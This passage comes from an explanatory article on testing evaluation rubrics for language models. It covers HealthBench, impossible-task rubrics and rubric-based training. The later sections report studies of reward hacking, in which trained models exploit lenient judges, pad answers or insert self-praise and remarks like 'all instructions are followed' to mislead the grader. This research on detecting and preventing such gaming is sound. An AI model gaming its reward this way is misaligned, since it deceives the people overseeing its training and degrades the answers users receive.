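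These results are useful because they don't depend on the rubrics that *RubricArmor* generated. But they aren't fully independent, because GPT-4.1 judged all the final answers and a smaller version of that model, GPT-4.1-mini, supplied the rewards in training. The experiments also didn't directly measure whether the trained models had learned to game the rubric.

### Choosing between the two methods

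The methods are good at different things, but the headline figures don't show which is better, because the researchers used different benchmarks, judges and rules for ties.

Mubric changes one thing in an answer at a time. If the score doesn't change, the rubric's author knows which defect the rubric missed, and can report the share of defects the rubric caught for each type. *RubricArmor*'s attacker can find weaknesses that aren't on any list, including answers that are useless overall even though every part looks fine. An author with a long list of known mistakes would probably get more from Mubric's approach. Someone about to train a model on a rubric has more reason to attack it, because training, like the attacker, pushes towards answers that score well.

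*RubricArmor*'s two thresholds are also rather lenient. An attack succeeds only if the answer gets full marks, so a terrible answer that loses one minor point doesn't lead to a repair. A repair only has to make the answer fail one criterion, which may barely lower its score. Suppose an answer recommending ibuprofen to someone on warfarin meets five equally weighted criteria, and *RubricArmor* adds a sixth that the answer fails. The dangerous answer still scores 5/6, or 83%. Mubric would also count this defect as caught, so with either method, whoever writes the rubric may still need a rule that overrides the total.

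### Needless criteria and excessive strictness

An attacker can keep inventing errors well after they stop being realistic. Few models would put Paris in Asia, and an author could never add a criterion for every false statement about France. A new criterion can also cause good answers to fail. For example, "States that Paris is in Europe" would fail a good answer that gives only the name of the city.

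*RubricArmor* adds few criteria. On JudgeBench, the average number of criteria per rubric rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most repairs must have reworded or replaced existing ones. *Rubricon* instead adds criteria and later removes some. In one step, it generates deliberately weak answers, and a reviewer who hasn't seen the rubric lists their defects. A model then writes criteria for the defects that the rubric doesn't cover. This step raised the average correlation with expert rubrics from 0.362 to 0.388, while the average rubric grew from 24.6 criteria to 28.3.

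That independently supports using bad answers, since the standard was experts' rubrics rather than preference labels. One more step brought the rubrics to an average of 31.0 criteria. *Rubricon* then removed criteria that weaker models met more often than stronger ones, or that an evasive answer could satisfy. This left an average of 26.7 criteria and raised the correlation again, from 0.395 to 0.408. At least some of the deleted criteria had therefore been lowering the correlation, though they may have been in the rubrics from the start.

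Flawed answers test only for false passes, so a rubric that fails nearly everything would catch every planted defect. *RubricArmor*'s reviewer has instructions to reject repairs that exclude valid answers, but the judge doesn't grade any valid answers at that stage. Mubric does score the good answer again, but this tests only one way of answering well.

An author can test for false fails by making harmless changes to an answer. In the ibuprofen answer, the author could put the warnings first, give the dose in tablets or name heart failure instead of kidney disease. If the score falls, the rubric is too strict or the judge is reading it too literally.

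### When no attack succeeds

Suppose a rubric misses 10% of the defects in some large collection. If an author plants 20 of them, chosen at random, the chance that the rubric catches all 20 is

0.9²⁰ = 0.12

So a rubric with a serious weakness has about a one-in-eight chance of a perfect result. With 50 defects, the chance falls to 0.5%. But a larger sample helps only with the kinds of defect in the collection. Mubric's defect types come from 1,000 pairs of answers, and models labelled some of the OpenRubrics data. A mistake that the labellers didn't notice, or that both answers in a pair shared, won't be among those types.

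*RubricArmor*'s attacks aren't a random sample, so this calculation doesn't apply to them. More than half of its runs ended early, after three rounds without an accepted repair. This can happen either because the attacker found nothing or because it found a real flaw and the reviewer rejected every repair. Before treating an early stop as a good sign, a rubric's author should check the record for confirmed flaws that were never repaired.

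Just and colleagues checked planted software faults directly against a large set of known real ones, but nobody has yet done this for rubrics. Preference accuracy is an indirect substitute. A rubric's author can run a small version of the experiment by setting aside some bad answers that users or experts complained about, and not using them to write or repair the rubric. If the rubric catches the planted defects but gives these answers high scores, the planted defects did not represent the real ones.

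## How can rare and unusual requests be covered?

Planted defects test a rubric on requests its author already has, so they don't help with a request nobody thought to write, such as one from a user who has already taken a cold remedy containing ibuprofen. Software testers face the same problem, because a program can receive far more inputs than anyone could try. They have several ways of choosing a few inputs to represent the rest.

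### Classes, boundaries and pairs

Testers first divide the inputs into classes whose members the program should treat alike, then test one member of each class. American ibuprofen packaging gives adult directions for people aged 12 and over and warns of a higher risk of stomach bleeding from age 60. An author could therefore use three age classes, with one request each about a 6-year-old, a 35-year-old and an 80-year-old.

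Mistakes are especially common at the edges of a class, where a programmer may write "over 12" instead of "12 or over". Testers therefore add cases on both sides of each boundary, here ages 11, 12, 59 and 60. Quantities such as doses also have boundaries. If the daily limit is 1,200 mg, a model should tell a user who has taken five 200 mg tablets today that they can take one more, but tell a user who has taken six that they can't.

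Combinations are harder, because their number grows so quickly. Suppose four factors matter for a headache question (the person, other medicines, health conditions and the type of headache), and each has three values. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, but nine requests are enough to include every pair of values:

| Person | Other medicine | Condition | Headache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult of 35 | None | None | Mild |
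| Adult of 35 | Warfarin | Stomach ulcer | Daily for a month |
| Adult of 35 | Cold remedy with ibuprofen | Kidney disease | Sudden and severe |
| Child of six | None | Stomach ulcer | Sudden and severe |
| Child of six | Warfarin | Kidney disease | Mild |
| Child of six | Cold remedy with ibuprofen | None | Daily for a month |
| 80-year-old | None | Kidney disease | Daily for a month |
| 80-year-old | Warfarin | None | Sudden and severe |
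| 80-year-old | Cold remedy with ibuprofen | Stomach ulcer | Mild |

Four factors form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, 54 in total. Each request contains six of these combinations, so covering all 54 takes at least nine requests. The reduction is larger with more factors. Ten factors with three values each have 59,049 combinations, but about 15 requests cover every pair of values.

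The nine requests cover every pair but only 36 of the 108 possible triples. They don't include, for example, an 80-year-old with an ulcer who takes warfarin. A request that contains two dangers may also fail to test one of them. A model that advises against ibuprofen for anyone taking warfarin will do so in the second row, even if it doesn't account for ulcers. The author can check each danger separately by adding eight requests that each change one thing about the first row, which makes 17 in total.

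### CheckList and its successors

None of these methods helps if the author forgets a factor. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave testers of language software a list to start from. Their method, CheckList, is a grid with capabilities down the side, such as handling negation, names, typing errors and the order of events. Across the top are three types of test, which also work for rubrics:

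| Type of test | CheckList example | Rubric example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: a simple case with a known answer | "The food is not poor" should not count as negative | A correct answer about a healthy adult should score highly |
| Invariance: a change that shouldn't matter | Replacing one city with another in a tweet should not change its sentiment | Changing the user's name should not change an answer's score |
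| Directional expectation: a change with a predictable effect | Adding "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive | Adding "I take warfarin" to the request should lower the score of an answer that recommends 400 mg |

In the tests, commercial products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon misjudged 90% to 100% of sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." BERT, a research model, misjudged 84.8% of them, although it correctly judged 91.5% of the sentences with negation in a standard test set.

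Ribeiro and colleagues then gave 18 people two hours to test a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Six worked without help, six had the list of capabilities, and six also had templates for generating many similar sentences. These are the averages per person:

| | No help | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
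| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the list. Templates multiplied the number of cases by about 40 but added only 0.7 bugs, which is less than the variation between participants. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, but another person's ratings gave nearly the same totals. In a separate session of about five hours, the Microsoft team behind one of the commercial products found many new bugs in it, though they had already tested it extensively.

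*AutoTestForge* (2025) lists offshoots of CheckList for translation, hate speech detection and clinical text, and tries to automate the manual work they still require. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies similar ideas to models that learn a task from examples in their instructions. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) combines model judges with exact checks, human review, adversarial tests and repeated runs, because model judges have biases.

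A grid can also reveal gaps in a whole field. *InclusionMed* (2026) sorts medical benchmarks by whose needs they represent (patients, clinicians or administrators) and by what they test (knowledge, reasoning or action). The project screened 388 candidates and added a benchmark of its own. The resulting five benchmarks fill three of the nine cells, and none is mainly about helping patients.

### Criteria that apply only in some situations

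A rubric that applies to many requests needs some conditional criteria, such as "If the user takes a blood thinner, the response advises against ibuprofen." The rubric's author must also decide how to score such a criterion when its condition doesn't hold. Suppose the author adds this one, with a weight of 4, to the original ibuprofen rubric, under which a response earned 6 of 14 points. The user takes no other medicines.

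| What the judge does with the criterion | Score |
|---|---|
| Marks it as not met | 6/18 = 0.33 |
| Marks it as met | 10/18 = 0.56 |
| Leaves it out of the calculation | 6/14 = 0.43 |

The last option is the fairest, because the response neither gains nor loses points over a medicine the user doesn't take. The judge therefore needs a third verdict, "does not apply". If each request has its own rubric, the author can instead include only the criteria that apply.

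Many conditional criteria need a partner for the opposite situation. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark, list 73 general criteria that physicians consulted when they wrote rubrics for 2,500 cases. Several of them form pairs:

| Decision | One side | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to send the user for urgent care | Say so clearly if an emergency is reasonably possible | Don't cause alarm over minor symptoms that will pass |
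| Whether to ask or answer | Ask for important facts that are missing | Don't ask for facts of little value or withhold everything that is safe to say |
| Whether to refuse | Refuse to spread medical misinformation | Don't refuse legitimate tasks, such as explaining symptoms |

A rubric that covers only one kind of case rewards a model for doing the same thing every time. If every headache request in a test set describes an emergency, a model that sends everyone to hospital gets full marks. An author can prevent this by writing requests in pairs that differ in one fact, such as whether a headache built up over an afternoon or came on within seconds.

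When a request leaves out information, a good response doesn't always have to ask for it. Zheng and colleagues' list also allows a conditional answer that says what to do in each case. "Don't take ibuprofen if you are on a blood thinner" may be more useful than a question, particularly to someone who won't write back. If a criterion requires a question, this answer would wrongly fail.

### HealthBench as a worked example

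OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation according to Zheng and colleagues. Models generated most of the conversations, and others came from people trying to make models fail or from prompts based on internet searches.

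OpenAI organised the conversations into seven themes: emergency referrals, context-seeking, global health, health data tasks, expertise-tailored communication, responding under uncertainty, and response depth. Most of these describe a situation or a decision rather than a branch of medicine. Context-seeking, for example, concerns when to ask for more information and when to answer, and it applies to a rash as well as a broken wrist.

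The developers deliberately chose difficult conversations, so rare situations appear more often than they would in a random sample of users' questions. This helps with coverage, but it also means we can't use a score of 60% to estimate how often an ordinary user gets a bad answer.

The physicians gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. GPT-4.1 judges the criteria one at a time, and each conversation's score is the points earned divided by the points possible, as in the ibuprofen example. The overall benchmark score is the average across conversations, or zero if that average is negative (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026).

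Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation. A smaller version, HealthBench Consensus, uses 34 important criteria that several physicians validated, according to *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026). These criteria recur across 3,671 conversations, so an evaluator can see how often a model makes a particular mistake. Another version, HealthBench Hard, contains 1,000 difficult conversations.

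Physicians still disagree about whether responses meet the Consensus criteria. *MeditronFO* (2026) measures their agreement with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts. Coin-toss verdicts would score at most about 0.5. Physicians scored 0.672 against other physicians who had marked the same response, and a model judge, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.698.

Despite that similarity, HealthBench scores from different judges are not comparable. With Gemma as the judge, the model gpt-oss-120b scored 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's published figure on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on Hard, but 6.4 points lower on Consensus.

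### What an average hides

A model that gives a safe answer 95% of the time sounds reliable. But if ten people ask the same question and the answers vary independently, the chance that all ten are safe is

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

The chance that at least one person gets an unsafe answer is therefore about 40%. For all ten answers to be safe 95% of the time, the model would need a pass rate of about 99.5% per answer.

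The same average can also come from a different pattern, in which a model always answers 95 of 100 requests safely and always fails the other five. Repeating the requests won't reveal any new failures, and the developer needs to find what the five have in common. If they are the only requests about warfarin, the model fails every warfarin user. An evaluator can distinguish the two patterns by sampling each request several times and reporting the scores by situation.

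HealthBench includes a measure for the first pattern, called worst-of-k (or worst-at-k). The evaluator samples *k* responses to each request, keeps the lowest score, and averages these minimums across requests. Suppose five responses to one request score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.70, but the worst of the five is 0.1. For worst-of-2, the evaluator can average the minimum over all ten possible pairs. Four pairs contain the 0.1, five have a minimum of 0.8, and one has a minimum of 0.9:

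(4 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.9) ÷ 10 = 0.53

A low minimum score can come from the judge rather than the model. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of good responses, the chance that it fails at least one of 16 good responses is 1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%. An evaluator should therefore read the worst responses before drawing conclusions from their scores.

Averaging over criteria can also hide failures. Each case in ClinConsensus has 30 equally weighted criteria, and Zheng and colleagues give no credit to a response that meets fewer than ten. They chose ten because physicians' own answers met 10.2 criteria on average. This rule lowered GPT-5.2's score from 52.1% to 32.9%. They present this as evidence that many responses earn scattered points without covering enough.

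Most of that drop, however, comes from the new formula, which divides the number of criteria met beyond nine by 21. If every GPT-5.2 response had met exactly 52.1% of its criteria, or 15.6 of them, the new score would be (15.6 − 9) ÷ 21, or about 32%. The individual cases are better evidence. In 160 of the 2,500 cases, none of the 11 models met ten or more criteria. In one of these, about a patient on immunotherapy with suspected lung inflammation, every model left out the same specialist tests and treatment steps. The models also met 60.2% of the general criteria that recur across cases, such as those about communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of the criteria specific to one case.

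### Where HealthBench stands now

HealthBench no longer separates current models well. The *InclusionMed* project tested eight models on it, from flagships to much smaller ones, and dropped it because the standard deviation of their scores was no more than 4 points. OpenAI still uses it and includes a section on it in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

A successor, *HealthBench Professional*, contains 525 physician-written conversations about real tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. Three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric. The developers selected difficult examples about 3.5 times as often as random sampling would have, and they adjust scores for length. The software company Vellum reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4%, which leaves room for improvement.

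*InclusionMed* breaks down ten leading models' results on this benchmark into eight areas. Seven of the models did worst at gathering and clarifying information, where the median was 66.1% of the available weight. But only 201 of the 2,331 criteria in the project's benchmarks test this area, so a model that is bad at asking questions loses little of its overall score. Differences between models can also be much larger in one area than in others. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 59.5 on medical understanding, close to GPT-6 Astra's 63.7, but 21.0 on safety and ethics, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.5.

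The project collected eight responses to each request but averaged them, so these figures don't show how bad the worst responses were.

### Requests that a model should not answer as asked

Some requests are impossible or leave out something essential. The right response is to point this out, but a rubric that assumes the task is possible will penalise that response. Zhang and colleagues describe two examples from RubricBench.

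In the first example, a user wants Java code that converts any SQL database query into one for MongoDB, "to handle all the cases". The two systems differ too much for that to be realistic. The human-written rubric requires the response to say so, define which queries it supports, and write code for those. The generated rubric requires the code to handle "all the cases" and to use a particular software library that the user never mentioned. It therefore favours a partial converter presented as complete over an honest answer with a limited scope.

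In the second, a user asks, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. One response asks for the rate, and the other assumes 3% and calculates a result. The response that asks scores higher under the human rubric, but the one that guesses scores higher under the generated rubric, which checks the arithmetic. A single deposit of 120,000 would grow to about 291,000 at 3% a year, but to about 519,000 at 5%. The user might also have meant yearly deposits.

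The human rubric may be too strict here, though. It rules out any specific calculation based on guessed values, so it would probably fail a response that shows the results at several rates and asks which one applies. A better criterion would be "Asks for the interest rate, or states the assumed rate beside each result and says that the answer depends on it".

Generated rubrics have a similar problem with harmful requests. When Gemini-3-Flash judged RubricBench's safety pairs using rubrics from three generation methods, it chose the right response only 25% to 29% of the time, well below chance. With human rubrics, which specified when to refuse, it chose correctly 89% to 91% of the time. The generated rubrics probably rewarded responses for doing what the user asked.

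### Testing rubrics on impossible tasks

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, studied this failure on a larger scale. Each of their 169 tasks has a few documents and a question that pushes for a conclusion the documents don't support.

| Why an honest answer can't give the requested conclusion | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Credible sources contradict one another | 41 |
| Other evidence undermines the apparent support | 27 |
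| The evidence is too weak for a definite answer | 26 |
| The documents don't support a claim that the question assumes | 25 |
| The documents contradict the question's premise | 25 |
| The question demands a complete list that nobody could finish | 25 |

A model writes a rubric from the question and documents, with no hint that the task is impossible. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as highly as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer and a fixed honest one. Finally, Opus 5 checks the first answer against a certificate, which lists what the evidence does and doesn't permit. The rubric fails if the first answer violates the certificate but scores at least as well as the honest one.

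One question asks for a single, definite probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that the lack of trials meant there was no chance of prevention. An answer of 0.0% scored 100, while the honest answer, that the documents give no such probability, scored 36.

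Qin and colleagues compared 11 rubric writers on 150 tasks, and failure rates ranged from 8% for Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, failure rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on the certificates never failed on those 45 tasks, so it is possible to write rubrics that work for them. But the certificates are in effect an answer key, which a rubric author wouldn't normally have.

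The exact failure rates depend heavily on which model checks the answers. For one set of 45 rubrics and answers, the rate was 33% with Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Chance also affects whether a rubric fails. Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 tasks, and for 27 tasks, some of the six failed and others did not.

Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat. Failures on the 45 tasks fell from 30 to 22 for Sonnet 5, from 19 to 16 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 16 to 10 for Opus 5, though only Sonnet 5's improvement was clearly larger than chance would explain. The instruction helped more when evidence was weak than when sources conflicted. Qin and colleagues didn't check whether it also made the rubrics reward needless refusals.

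That check matters because a rubric that always rewards "the evidence doesn't say" would do very well on impossible tasks. The benchmark therefore includes 48 answerable questions, 36 of which resemble the impossible ones. Both "yes" and "no" answers can also be overconfident. For a question about vitamin D, an early certificate accepted "No, it does not reduce mortality", although the evidence was too weak to support a yes or a no. The researchers changed the certificate to reject both.

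A rubric author can write an answerable version of each impossible request in the same way. For the savings question, the answerable version would include the interest rate and specify that the 120,000 is a single deposit. A response that still asks for the rate should lose points.

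## What happens when a model is trained to score well on a rubric?

A missing criterion makes some of a benchmark's scores misleading, but in a training rubric it can make the model itself worse. If a model gets full marks during training for conclusions the evidence doesn't support, it will draw more of them.

### What the theory predicts

The problem is older than rubrics. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed an AI system whose goal mentions only some of the qualities its user cares about. They assumed that:

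- The user always prefers more of each quality.
- The qualities compete for limited resources, so once these run out, improving one quality means giving up some of another.
- Each quality has a lowest possible value.
- The system keeps raising its score towards the maximum, whatever happens to the qualities its goal leaves out.

Under these assumptions, if the system settles on a final state, every quality the rubric omits ends at its lowest value. If one were any higher, the system could still raise its score by moving resources from that quality to one the rubric includes.

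Suppose a model has 10 units of effort to divide between making its ibuprofen answers complete and making them accurate. An answer's quality is its completeness multiplied by its accuracy, and accuracy can't fall below 1. The rubric tests only completeness.

| Stage of training | Completeness (tested) | Accuracy (not tested) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 25 |
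| Late | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| End | 9 | 1 | 9 |

The rubric score rises throughout training, but quality peaks early and ends below where it started. Moving one unit of effort from accuracy to completeness raises quality from 16 to 21 at the start of training but lowers it from 16 to 9 at the end. The final quality depends on how far accuracy can fall. If its lowest value were 3, quality would end at 7 × 3 = 21, still above the starting 16.

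Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that overall quality will eventually fall below any chosen level if something left out of a system's goal can get bad enough, and if changing things too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but its goal covers only two of these. Whichever two they choose, the outcome eventually becomes worse than it was at the start.

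A shared budget is a plausible assumption for language models, since a response has limited space and its reader has limited patience. But if a model makes avoidable mistakes, its responses can become more complete and more accurate at the same time, and developers stop training long before the score reaches its maximum. The theorem also doesn't predict when the decline will begin.

The same analysis suggests two remedies. One is to hold every omitted quality constant, which is difficult because nobody has a list of them. The usual training penalty for moving away from the original model is arguably a crude attempt at this. The other is to keep updating the goal during training. At the start of the example, an extra unit of completeness is worth 8 and one of accuracy is worth 2. Late in training, these values are reversed, so the rubric should switch to testing accuracy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell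 proved that such updates improve the outcome if they are frequent enough and the system doesn't waste resources.

### When the judge makes mistakes

A model can also raise its score by exploiting the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the training-data supplier Scale AI, measured this separately from the effects of an incomplete rubric.

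The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and another on 19,806 science prompts. They did each training run twice, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the responses with the same rubrics. On responses from before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

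Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. The table shows the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Subject | Weak judge, start of training | Weak judge, end of training | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

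With the weak judge, most of the new credit at the end of training was undeserved. The true figures could be higher, because a criterion counts as wrongly credited only if the whole panel rejects it. But the panel also makes mistakes. On a separate set of responses, its unanimous rejections matched experts' verdicts with a macro F1 of about 0.80.

Against the same experts, the weak judge scored 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science, and the strong judge scored 0.80 in both. The judges differed by only 4 to 6 points on ordinary responses, but training led to a roughly sevenfold difference in wrongly credited criteria, because it rewards judge errors that favour the model. A developer who checks a judge only on ordinary responses will underestimate how much its errors matter.

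Training with the weak judge still helped at first. The medical model's score on HealthBench rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. The weak judge's own scores didn't show this decline. They kept rising until the end of training or very close to it. In larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the share of undeserved new credit again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

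GPT-5.4 then described why the judge was wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups. The examples here use the ibuprofen question.

| Error | Share | Criterion | Response that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | States a single dose and a daily limit | "Take 400 mg." |
| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | Tells people with a stomach ulcer to ask a doctor first | "Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach." |
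| Matches the topic but not the exact claim | 29.4% | States that the daily limit is 1,200 mg | "Don't take too much in one day." |

The proportions hardly changed with the judge, the subject or the stage of training. The model evidently used the same tricks more often during training and didn't develop new ones. Rubric authors can prevent many errors of the first kind by splitting compound criteria, but the criteria in the other two examples are already specific, and a weak judge accepts the answers anyway.

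### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether an incomplete rubric does harm even when the judge is accurate. They compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model's answers on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged each pair with the rubric and again without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

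The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

This looks a lot like the two-quality example, because completeness improved while almost everything else got worse. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

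Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the balance of the criteria is responsible. A presence criterion rewards a response for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. An absence criterion penalises a fault, such as a false claim. When a model classified 12,956 criteria from the rubrics, presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. In the original ibuprofen rubric, the split is 70% to 30%. The imbalance is understandable, because a rubric's author can list what a good answer contains but can't list every way an answer could be misleading or long-winded.

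During training, the weighted share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can meet those criteria with a stock sentence. For criteria that require a specific fact, the share rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. When the answers to a given prompt met more presence criteria, they tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). Nobody trained a second model on the same prompts with more weight on absence criteria, so we don't know whether a better balance would have prevented the decline. Training might have lengthened the answers anyway, for example because the judge is more lenient with long ones. Each configuration also had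 only one training run.

The judges without a rubric may not be a fair standard either. They were instructed to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A separate rating for conciseness may have drawn more attention to length. These instructions amounted to a short rubric that penalised what the trained model had learned to do. The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with meeting presence criteria (−0.01), so the longer answers may have contained more errors mainly because they made more claims. Counting errors is defensible in medicine, where one false claim can do harm however many true ones surround it, but no doctors or patients compared the answers.

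The result was also weaker on HealthBench prompts. Excluding ties, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 68% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original on 57%. The overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effects to HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics, in which absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. That can't explain the smaller fall in the ratings, because the same model was tested and the judges who gave the ratings never used HealthBench's criteria. A more likely reason is that the model's answers to these prompts were shorter, at about 3,400 characters.

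Other judges without a rubric have also favoured answers from models trained on rubrics. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on human-written rubrics for everyday requests. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 30.0% to 46.4%, but the length-adjusted rate barely changed, from 28.2% to 28.0%, so longer answers may account for the whole gain. Across these studies, training made answers longer and more complete, but whether they were better depends on how much the reader minds the length and the extra errors.

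### Watching the gaming begin

Reward hacking is difficult to study in ordinary training because nobody knows the true quality of each response, and judges have many overlapping preferences. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the problem by adding a preference that the researchers chose. In their system, CHERRL, one judge grades a response with the rubric, and another checks for an irrelevant feature, such as a certain word or a sentence praising the response. A response with the feature earns a bonus of 0.5. The researchers record the two parts of the score separately, so they can see when the model starts optimizing for the bonus.

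The experiment covered four features on each of two datasets, HealthBench and the instruction-following dataset VerInstruct. The model, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases. Gaming counted as having begun once the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature had each passed its threshold. The analysis used the most common result across 12 pairs of thresholds.

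| Dataset | Feature that earns the bonus | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which gaming begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means the feature was less common in successful responses. Gaming began later when the ratio was low, perhaps because training reinforces features that accompany good answers. Six cases are too few to be sure of the pattern, but it suggests developers should look early for tricks that resemble good work.

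Some bonuses also did more damage than others. Training on HealthBench without a bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for certain words, the score rose only to 44.4, and with a bonus for blessings, to 43.2. With a bonus for self-praise, it fell to 36.1. After training on VerInstruct, all three models that learned to game the bonus scored lower on a related benchmark than the untrained model.

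A bonus of 0.5 is large in a system that counts any rubric score above 0.5 as a success, and a single defined feature is easier to track than a real judge's mixture of preferences. The rubric score also comes from a model, which has its own biases. CHERRL is therefore more useful for testing ways to detect reward hacking than for estimating how common it is.

Wang and colleagues built a detector from a language model that reads the training records, compares early and late responses, and narrows down when a suspicious habit appeared. It had the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The best version was off by 120 steps in total across the six runs, or 20 on average. Most of that error came from the format run, where gaming emerged so gradually that different thresholds put its start anywhere from step 301 to step 443. General-purpose coding agents were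 off by 198 to 420 steps in total, and monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three runs. All six runs contained gaming, so these figures don't measure false alarms.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, had it write ten answers to each prompt, and calculated how much less probable those answers would have been without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write such answers unaided. When it stops shrinking, further training is probably not improving the model. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. But the panel used the same rubric, so the gap wouldn't reveal a decline in something the rubric omits.

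### Better judges and criteria against known tricks

A stronger judge is the most direct way to reduce judging errors, and it seems to help with the other problem too. In the ratings without a rubric, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Even so, the best of the four trained models beat the original on only 37.6% of prompts.

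Developers can also train a judge. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Llama 4 Maverick to judge instruction-following, using human verdicts on about 19,000 prompts. Its agreement with people, measured by F1, rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

In early experiments by He et al., the model in training learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge. They added two criteria to every rubric. One requires the response to be free of odd additions such as lengthy self-evaluation, and the other requires it to be complete, with no final sentence cut off. They report that this fully solved the problem, but they support the claim with examples instead of measurements. The whole method raised the model's score on their benchmark from 51.4% to 58.1%, but they give no separate figure for the two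 criteria.

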